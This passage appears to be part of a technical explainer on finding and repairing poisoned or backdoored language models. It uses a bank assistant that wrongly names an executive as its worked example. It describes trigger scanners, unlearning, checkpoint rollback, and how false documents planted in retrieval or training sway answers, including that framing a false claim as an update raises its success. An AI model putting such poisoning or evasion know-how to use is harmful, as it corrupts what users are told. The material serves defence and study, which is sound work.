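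However, many answers change for reasons other than an attack. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on recent facts, its accuracy on earlier history fell from 46% to 35%. At that rate, comparing answers to 10,000 questions would turn up at least 1,100 that had gone from right to wrong without an attack, plus others that changed because the facts had. The developer can narrow these down by searching the update's text for each new answer. Often no page will support a mistake caused by forgetting, whereas 15 will support "Hale".

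False training text can also affect facts that it doesn't mention. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B on false facts about 50 famous people, and the model also got worse at answering the same kinds of question about other people. A developer who asked the model who runs each of 500 companies might therefore see a general rise in errors. But *RESTOR* used 3,000 passages full of false facts, so 15 pages might have no visible effect on other companies.

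### Scanning for triggers

Fact tests won't find a backdoor unless a question happens to contain the trigger. Malware scanners won't find it either, because a backdoor doesn't run malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that detects backdoored models without knowing the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned text, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce some of what it has memorised, which may include the trigger. It then tests candidate phrases for two signs of a trigger: the model's output becomes much less random, and its attention shows what The Hacker News (2026) calls a "double triangle" pattern, in which the model processes the trigger largely in isolation. Partial or approximate versions of a trigger can also activate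 the backdoor, so the scanner may not have to recover the exact phrase.

According to AI News, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, and it reconstructed working triggers for most of the models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. Thirteen is a small sample, though, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right.

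The scanner is designed for fixed phrases and may do much worse when the trigger is a topic or a tone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it.

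Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches a model's weights for the trigger of a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 medium, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary. It is less reliable when an attacker trains the model to evade it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network but not overall, and Khilar leaves that problem unsolved.

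Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to find by examining a model's internal activity. Gaperon-8B's developers planted a harmless nine-token Latin phrase in its pretraining text, and the phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that the trigger's signal travels through the network separately from the model's ordinary processing of language, so a search of the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

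Knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee that the model can be repaired. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied similar language-switching triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features could suppress the switch.

### Tracing a bad answer to training text

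If a user reports that the model names Hale, the developer should first search the update's text for "Norvane" and "Hale". This takes almost no effort and would find all 15 pages. It is less useful if the model has picked up a general bias against Norvane, because there may be no particular words to search for.

Influence functions estimate how much each training text contributed to an answer. With the sign chosen so that a high score means support, the formula is

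support(page, answer) = ∇L(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(page)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and the Hessian H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. In a model with two weights where H is the identity, a page's score is the dot product of its gradient and the answer's gradient. If the gradient for the answer "Hale" is (3, 1), a false page with gradient (2, 1) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7, and a recipe with gradient (−1, 3) scores 0.

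For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store or invert. Calculating a gradient for every page in the update would take about as much computation as repeating the update. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several ways to avoid these problems, such as approximating the Hessian, compressing the gradients or following the model through training. Other methods retrain the model on random subsets of the data.

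The approximations run on language models, but they may trace facts poorly. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites earlier work in which the scores depended largely on the surface form of the text and were poor at recovering factual content. A page that names another company's chief executive in the same words might therefore outrank one that names Hale in different words.

Two alternatives avoid the Hessian. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which found the standard calculation intractable at its scale, searches for the training passages whose internal representations most resemble the answer's. It acknowledges that similarity doesn't show what caused the answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model slightly towards and away from the suspect answer, then measures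 which training texts the model predicts better or worse as a result. This method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but the paper still calls the general problem open.

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method specifically for detecting poisoned training data. It needs only one image affected by the attack, plus the full training set. The software gives that image a random label and blurs, rotates or recolours it, then recalculates the influence of every training image. Each change breaks the link between the poisoned images and the wrong answer, so their influence drops, while that of clean images shows no consistent pattern. The software flags images whose influence falls sharply under nearly all the changes.

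The researchers tested this detection method on sets of 50,000 small images, each with 125 to 500 poisoned images. It led to better repairs than the other detection methods they tried, including ordinary influence functions, which found few of the poisoned images. A version for text might replace "Hale" with random names and see which pages lose influence, but these experiments don't show whether that would work on a language model.

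### Training on corrections

Once the developer knows that "Hale" is wrong, the repair that needs the least compute is to train the model on pages that name Ruiz. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a million tokens of corrections would take 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, a fifty-thousandth as many as the update took.

This repairs only the facts someone has identified as wrong, and it requires knowing the right answers. A few short corrections may fix the model's answer to a direct question without changing what it writes in a letter to Norvane's shareholders. If the 15 false pages stay in the corpus, the next update could undo the correction.

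Corrections are even less likely to remove a backdoor, which further training on clean text weakens only slowly. Microsoft points out that backdoors remained in models after Anthropic tried a range of safety post-training methods.

### Unlearning

Unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training texts without repeating the training. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that had never trained on them. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that many methods called unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers. It cites experiments in which a little fine-tuning, or storing the weights less precisely, brought back information that a model had supposedly forgotten. If a bank compressed a repaired model in this way to fit its own computers, the model might answer "Hale" again.

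Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining the model without the poison.

Most of the experiments used image classifiers. The language test used GPT-2 with 355 million weights, fine-tuned to judge 25,000 film reviews. The researchers poisoned 1.5% of the reviews so that a trigger word, such as "Disney", would produce the wrong verdict. No method removed this backdoor. A common check tries to tell from a model's loss whether it has trained on a given example. This check was misleading in the image tests, where most methods did well on it even though the poison still affected the model.

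Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing their effect takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, which would explain why further training on clean data doesn't help. The evidence for both comes from much simpler models than GPT-2.

Gradient ascent, one of the eight methods, runs training in reverse so that the poisoned text becomes less probable. This can do damage because the poisoned text resembles the rest of the data. A page that falsely names Hale may also give Norvane's correct address, and gradient ascent makes both less probable. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that such methods can leave a model further from the retrained version than it was at the start. The paper proves this for a simple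 statistical model, and in its tests on image classifiers, most runs either changed the model little or broke it.

*MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success on image classifiers also varied greatly with the type of poisoning and how the attacker had set it up.

### Recovering what the model knew before

RESTOR gives a more hopeful result for false facts. Rezaei and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, and it got 66% right. They then trained it on passages that mixed false claims, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, with true facts about other subjects. Finally, they tried to recover the original answers using only the corrupted model, those passages and some ordinary web text.

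In one set of tests, corruption lowered the model's accuracy to 46%. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the false passages as examples of bad answers, raised it to 63%. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 46% to 35%, and KL, which pushes the model's predictions on the false passages away from those of the corrupted model, lowered it to 42%. The first three columns of the table cover facts the corruption changed from right to wrong, and the last covers facts it left intact.

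| Method | Right answer returned | New wrong answer | No change | Intact answers lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NPO | 73% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| KL | 39% | 50% | 11% | 26% |
| Gradient ascent | 21% | 66% | 12% | 32% |

The formulas suggest why NPO does less damage. Let r be a false word's current probability divided by its probability in the corrupted model. Gradient ascent pushes down on the word's log-probability with the same strength throughout. In NPO's simplest setting, the strength is

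2r ÷ (1 + r)

Negative preference optimization (NPO) multiplies the gradient-ascent update by a weight that starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the false answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. NPO therefore almost stops once the false answer has become unlikely, while plain gradient ascent continues and disturbs other knowledge.

The model recovered right answers without being given them, so the false training must have left much of the original knowledge in the weights. Recovery worked best for kinds of fact the model had known well, such as citizenship, and often failed for others, such as cause of death. This is a bad sign for Norvane, because a model that barely knew Ruiz might forget Hale and then name someone else.

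All three methods also failed to repair the damage from more confused text. Rezaei and colleagues took ordinary passages and replaced common names with the names of five of the famous people, changing "John" to "Nelson Mandela" throughout, for example. Accuracy on those people fell from 67% to 31%, and no method raised it above 32%.

The main experiment favoured the repair in two ways. The researchers knew all the false passages, and the corruption and the repair used LoRA with the same settings, so they changed the same small set of weights. A real update may change every weight. The results don't contradict those of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tested a backdoor and did not try NPO. Gradient ascent did poorly in both studies. NPO seems worth trying on a false fact that the model once answered correctly, but these results provide no evidence that it removes triggers.

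### Going back to a clean checkpoint

A more dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the update, remove the poisoned pages and run the update again. The usual rule of thumb for the cost is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

About two of the six operations run the token through the model, and the other four calculate how to adjust the weights. The table applies the rule to the 8-billion-weight model.

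| Job | Tokens | Operations | Cost relative to the update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeat the update | 50 billion | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| Repeat pretraining | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 300 |

If a chip performed 400 trillion operations a second, the update would take about 1,700 chip-hours and pretraining about 500,000. A developer who kept a clean checkpoint can therefore repair the model at modest expense instead of having to build it again. Keeping one is easy, since 8 billion weights take only 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A bank that ran the update itself on an open model may be able to download the original again.

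Repair takes more compute if the corruption is older. If the developer has made five such updates in sequence and the poison entered with the first, it has to repeat all five. That takes 1.2 × 10²² operations, still only a sixtieth of the compute used for pretraining. But if the poison was in the original pretraining text, the developer may have no clean checkpoint to return to. Even unlearning with a budget of 10% of pretraining compute would then take as many operations as 30 updates.

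A checkpoint that still answers "Ruiz" may already have trained on several of the false pages. It's safer for the developer to go back to the start of the update, or to choose a checkpoint using a record of the order in which the model trained on the pages.

Post-training starts from the pretrained weights, so the developer has to repeat it too. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would add only 2% to the computation for the update. Reinforcement learning takes more computation per token, about eight operations per weight, because the model has to generate the text before training on it. With 10 billion generated tokens, that would add 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 27%. The developer also has to repeat its safety tests, and this rule doesn't include the staff time they take.

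### Poison that nobody has found

Repeating the update removes only the poison that the developer has taken out of the text. If the developer finds only 10 of the 15 false pages, the model will train on the other five again.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker planted. With five pages naming Hale and 12 naming Ruiz, only 29% of the pages on the question would be false, so the model would probably answer "Ruiz". With a backdoor, the number of poisoned documents left matters more than the share removed. In Souly and colleagues' results, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not. By that measure, a developer who removed 250 of 500 poisoned documents would get the backdoor back, while one who removed 150 of 250 would leave only 100 and might not.

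In experiments on image classifiers, Goel and colleagues, in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1% of the training data and found that retraining did not remove the effect even when they knew 80% of the manipulated examples. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, also used image classifiers and compared retraining with methods that shrink the weights that matter much more to the known poison than to the rest of the data. These methods don't train the model again, so the undiscovered poison cannot restore the trigger.

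Schoepf and colleagues measured how often each repair method restored the correct labels to images containing the trigger. They varied how many of the poisoned examples they knew about, from one to all of them. On average, retraining corrected 41% of the labels and their own method corrected 94%, but their method lowered general accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. It looks promising for backdoors, but they didn't test it on language models.

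A developer who retrains can remove some clean pages along with the tainted ones without doing much harm. In the Δ-Influence experiments, retraining still worked well when the detector had wrongly flagged clean images, whereas gradient ascent and weight-shrinking methods greatly reduced accuracy. The developer could therefore drop every page from the sites that named Hale, including the untainted ones, and lose little from a corpus of 50 billion tokens.

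It should then rerun the fact tests during the repeated update. If ΔLL for Ruiz against Hale starts to fall, some of the false pages are probably still in the text, and the checkpoint where the fall starts shows roughly where to search.

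## Working out which route was corrupted

Suppose the bank's assistant uses every update route. The bank downloaded an open model and trained it further in June on business news and the bank's own files. Before answering, the assistant searches the document store and the web. In October, several loan officers report that it names Hale as Norvane's chief executive. The name could come from a memo, a web page, the June training text or an altered weight file, and the answer would look the same in each case.

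Most research deals with one route at a time. Xu and colleagues' review of retrieval security, for example, leaves out attacks confined to the weights. The bank therefore has to combine methods that researchers developed separately.

The bank should first confirm in the company register that Ruiz still runs Norvane. It should then save the reported questions, the logs and a copy of the weight file before anyone tries a repair. The table shows what the bank would expect to find if only one thing had gone wrong. The last column shows whether the running file would match the hash the bank recorded after the June training.

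| Likely source | Retrieval on | Retrieval off | Model before June, retrieval off | File matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text | Hale | Ruiz | Ruiz | Yes |
| June training text | Hale or Ruiz | Hale | Ruiz | Yes |
| Weight edit after June | Hale or Ruiz | Hale | Ruiz | No |
| The downloaded model, or an ordinary mistake | Hale or Ruiz | Hale | Hale | Yes |

One question in one wording isn't enough to fill in a row. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts containing a false statement and then asked about the same fact. Just rewording the question changed how often a model answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The bank should use perhaps ten wordings, ask each several times and keep the same set for every check.

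### Read the retrieved texts

If a retrieved memo names Hale, it may be the source of the answer, but the model might have said "Hale" without it. The bank can test this by replacing "Hale" with an invented name, say "Marsh", in all the retrieved texts and asking again. If the answer changes to "Marsh", the model is relying on the texts. If it stays "Hale", the name is probably coming from the weights.

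Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this kind of substitution on six small open models that nobody had tampered with. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify kept the original value, so those answers came from memory. Their results also suggest how to run the test:

- **Change titles as well as text.** An early version of the experiment left passage titles alone, which roughly doubled the measured rates.
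- **Choose a believable replacement.** When the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, one model with 14 billion weights answered from memory 8.5% of the time. When they moved it by 120 to 200 years, the figure was 17.6%.
- **Read the whole answer.** In about a quarter of cases, the same model gave both values and objected that the source looked wrong. A reply like that would show the bank what the weights contain.

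A citation is poor evidence of where an answer came from. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still cited a passage, even though the substitution had removed the stated value from every passage. Software that checks whether the passages support an answer did no better than chance at identifying these cases.

If none of the logged texts mentions Hale, the weights are the more likely source of the corruption, but only if the log contains exactly what the model read. A web page may have changed since the model read it, or the log may list the address without the snippet.

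An assistant that searches several times is harder to diagnose. An early result naming Hale could lead it to search for "Hale Norvane strategy", and most of the later pages would then mention Hale too. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) argues that inspecting the record of these searches can't establish which one caused the answer. To find out, the bank has to change the suspect result and rerun everything after it.

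### Ask again with retrieval off

For this check, the prompt must contain no documents, saved notes or stored answers, because a model told to ignore them may still use them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) told five models to use their own knowledge instead of a false document in the prompt. The models still gave the document's answer between 6% and 71% of the time.

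If the model now answers "Ruiz", the retrieved text is the likely source of the corruption. But a backdoor could produce the same result if its trigger was in one of the removed documents.

If the model still answers "Hale", the weights favour that name, but this doesn't show that anyone tampered with them. Without any document, Jeripity Venkata's five models answered only 40% to 62% of 450 factual questions correctly. To check for ordinary mistakes, the bank should ask about a few dozen companies of similar size. If the model gets many of those wrong too, "Hale" may be one. Repeated answers of "Hale" would suggest something other than guessing, because a model that is guessing will often give different names in different attempts and is unlikely to invent the one in a suspicious memo. But if Hale is Norvane's finance director, he would be a natural wrong guess.

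To rule out an attack, Zhang and colleagues remove the traced texts and ask the question again. They assume that attackers can poison only documents, so their test could mislead the bank. If someone had edited the weight file or tainted the training text, the bank would wrongly conclude that there was no attack.

The opposite error is also possible. The weights may favour "Hale" while the assistant answers "Ruiz", because it usually retrieves an accurate credit report. Staff would see the wrong name only when a search missed that report, and might dismiss it as a glitch. This is an inference from experiments showing that models readily follow documents, but those experiments used unaltered models. The bank should therefore run this check even when the assistant's ordinary answers look right.

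### Ask the previous checkpoint

The bank should next put the same questions to the model it had before June, again without retrieval. If that model answers "Ruiz" and the current one answers "Hale", the change could have come from the training text, an edit or forgetting, so the bank should also check whether answers about other companies got worse.

If both models answer "Hale", the cause predates June. Someone may have edited the model before the bank downloaded it, or its original training text may have contained the error. A fresh copy from the developer would help tell these two causes apart, unless it has the same fault.

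The older model could answer "Ruiz" and still be corrupted, so the bank should also compare the probabilities of both names. It should use versions with the same post-training, or differences in style may obscure the result.

A bank that rents a closed model can't do most of these checks, because only the provider can inspect the weights and the training text. The bank may be able to query an older version if the provider still offers one.

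### Compare the files and search the corpus

A matching hash rules out any edit to that file since June. If the hashes differ and the bank still has the file it saved straight after training, it can subtract those weights from the current ones to see whether the change looks like an edit. The pre-June model is a poor substitute, because the difference would include all the June training. The bank should also check any adapters.

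Finally, the bank should search the June corpus for pages that mention both Norvane and Hale. It should use the text that remained after filtering, since the model never trained on pages the filters removed. Fifteen pages naming Hale and two naming Ruiz would be a plausible cause, but one page among hundreds would not. If the search finds nothing, that rules out only pages that make the claim plainly. A page could still use Norvane's ticker symbol instead of its name, or say in another language that the finance director has taken over.

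A good match is evidence but not proof. A stronger test is to go back to the earlier checkpoint, remove the pages and repeat the update, which the bank may have to do anyway to repair the model.

### Which source wins a conflict

Recent models usually follow a document that contradicts what they learned, at least when it is the only one they see. Jeripity Venkata put one false sentence before each question, mostly about the makers of films and books. The table shows how often the models gave the false answer. In the middle column, the model had answered the question before it saw the sentence. The last column covers 100 of the 450 questions.

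| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

Some of these models didn't know many of the answers, so they had little knowledge to override. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false one more often when the subject was obscure (95% for the most obscure subjects and 71% for the most famous).

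A false document is less effective when the system retrieves it alongside others. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, planted one false document per question in three large collections and had the system retrieve five texts. They used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. When they simply stated the false answer in the document, GPT-5.5 repeated it for 30% to 46% of questions. When they presented it as an update, as CorruptRAG does, the rate rose to between 69% and 91%. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 40% to 66% with the simple statement and 80% to 91% with the update.

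Fouilhé and colleagues report that larger models tend to rely more on what they learned in training, but model families differ a lot. Post-training reduced the Qwen3 models' reliance on memory by about 13 percentage points on average, but increased it by about 21 in one version of Ministral-3. All 31 models were more likely to accept a false claim when a fluent passage supported it than when it was simply stated. The models answered from memory only 7% of the time on questions about companies' founders and headquarters, compared with 58% for countries' official languages. The smaller models had often never learned the company facts.

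One finding suggests the opposite for Norvane. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change or are disputed, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but his questions were mostly about facts that stay the same. A recent model will probably repeat the claim in a lone memo about an obscure company. If accurate files are retrieved with the memo, the result depends more on the memo's explanation for the disagreement.

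### How corruption spreads between routes

The checks may point to more than one source, because a single text can reach the assistant through several routes. A web page naming Hale can mislead the assistant's search today and enter a training corpus months later. If the page is gone by then, the bank will find nothing in its search results, but the updated model may still answer "Hale". The BBC reporter's hot-dog article tested the first half of this path, and the 0.13% estimate by Graf and colleagues covers part of the second. Neither followed one page from a search answer to a trained model, so the complete path is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

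A false answer can also enter the store as a document, for example when an employee asks for a briefing on Norvane, the assistant names Hale, and the employee files the briefing. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with four models that wrote articles from a mixture of accurate and false accounts over five rounds. In some runs, each round's articles became source material for the next, while other runs used outside texts instead. By the last round, reusing the articles had raised the share containing the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points, while the share endorsing it had fallen by 8.3 points. The articles increasingly reported the claim without endorsing it. Even a carefully worded briefing that says "some sources name Hale" passes the name on to the next reader.

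The outside texts were mostly false, so the 7.3 points show the effect of reuse when the sources are already bad. Liu also removed the false details from the reused articles, but the error persisted at nearly the same rate because false accounts kept arriving from outside. If the bank cleans up its briefings but leaves the original memo in place, it should expect a similar result.

Models may also favour their own writing. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, had models answer questions from web pages, turned the answers into articles and fed those back as sources. The 101 questions asked things like which restaurants are best. At the start, all ten of a model's answers named the same items for 3% of the questions. After the researchers replaced one source with an article the model had written, this rose to 23%. The models also cited their own articles more often than those articles'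 share of the sources would predict. Druck and Smith work at a marketing firm, and they left out questions with a single correct answer, so it is only an inference that a model would give extra weight to a filed briefing naming Hale.

Such material is already common in search results. An AI-text detector classed 39% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for Druck and Smith's questions in January 2026 as wholly or partly machine-written, and 43% in June. These pages aren't necessarily false, but Yu, Kim and Kim (*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, 2026) warn that harmful text can follow when machine-written pages crowd out other sources. In their test with deliberately harmful pages, keyword search exposed about 19% of the harmful content, while ranking by a language model suppressed more of it.

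If the false memo was in the store in June, the model trained on it, and deleting the file in October doesn't reverse that training. It is uncertain how strongly one memo would persist in the weights. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in conference papers and describes a related problem. Some of the citations may be old errors that a model learned in training and then repeated, but the study couldn't determine how many, or whether such repetition is widespread.

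Corruption can also start in the weights. An edited model may write Hale's name into meeting notes and customer letters, which will remain in the store after the bank replaces the model. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) describes such exchanges mathematically as an epidemic in which corpora and models infect each other. This helps in reasoning about the spread, but the paper doesn't measure how fast a false fact spreads.

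### What to switch off first

The bank has to act on the assistant before all the checks are finished. The order of the actions below is a judgement based on how quickly each one works and how much it burdens staff.

| Order | Action | What staff lose |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Stop the assistant saving notes and answers, and postpone any training | Memory of new conversations |
| 2 | Send questions about Norvane to an employee, and require approval for letters and payments | Quick answers about one borrower |
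| 3 | Turn off web search | Recent news |
| 4 | Replace the document store with a trusted copy | Files added since that copy |
| 5 | Return to the model from before June | Whatever the June training added |

The first two actions prevent further spread and cause little disruption, so the bank can take them within minutes of the first credible report. Turning off web search comes next because strangers can publish pages that it may retrieve, and the bank can turn it back on at once. Replacing the store is more disruptive because the assistant won't find a contract that arrived yesterday, and a loan officer who needs it will have to open the file herself.

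This order assumes that the weights are sound. If the model answers "Hale" with retrieval off, turning off search and the document store would make the assistant's answers worse by removing the accurate files that had been correcting the model. In that case, the bank should replace the model first and keep retrieval running on the trusted copy. It can check which case applies by asking a separate copy of the assistant a few questions before turning anything off for everyone.

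If the older model also answers "Hale", going back to it won't help. The bank would have to use a different model or keep sending Norvane questions to an employee until it has one.

The bank should resume saving and training last. If it restarts training while old briefings still name Hale, the repaired model will relearn the name.
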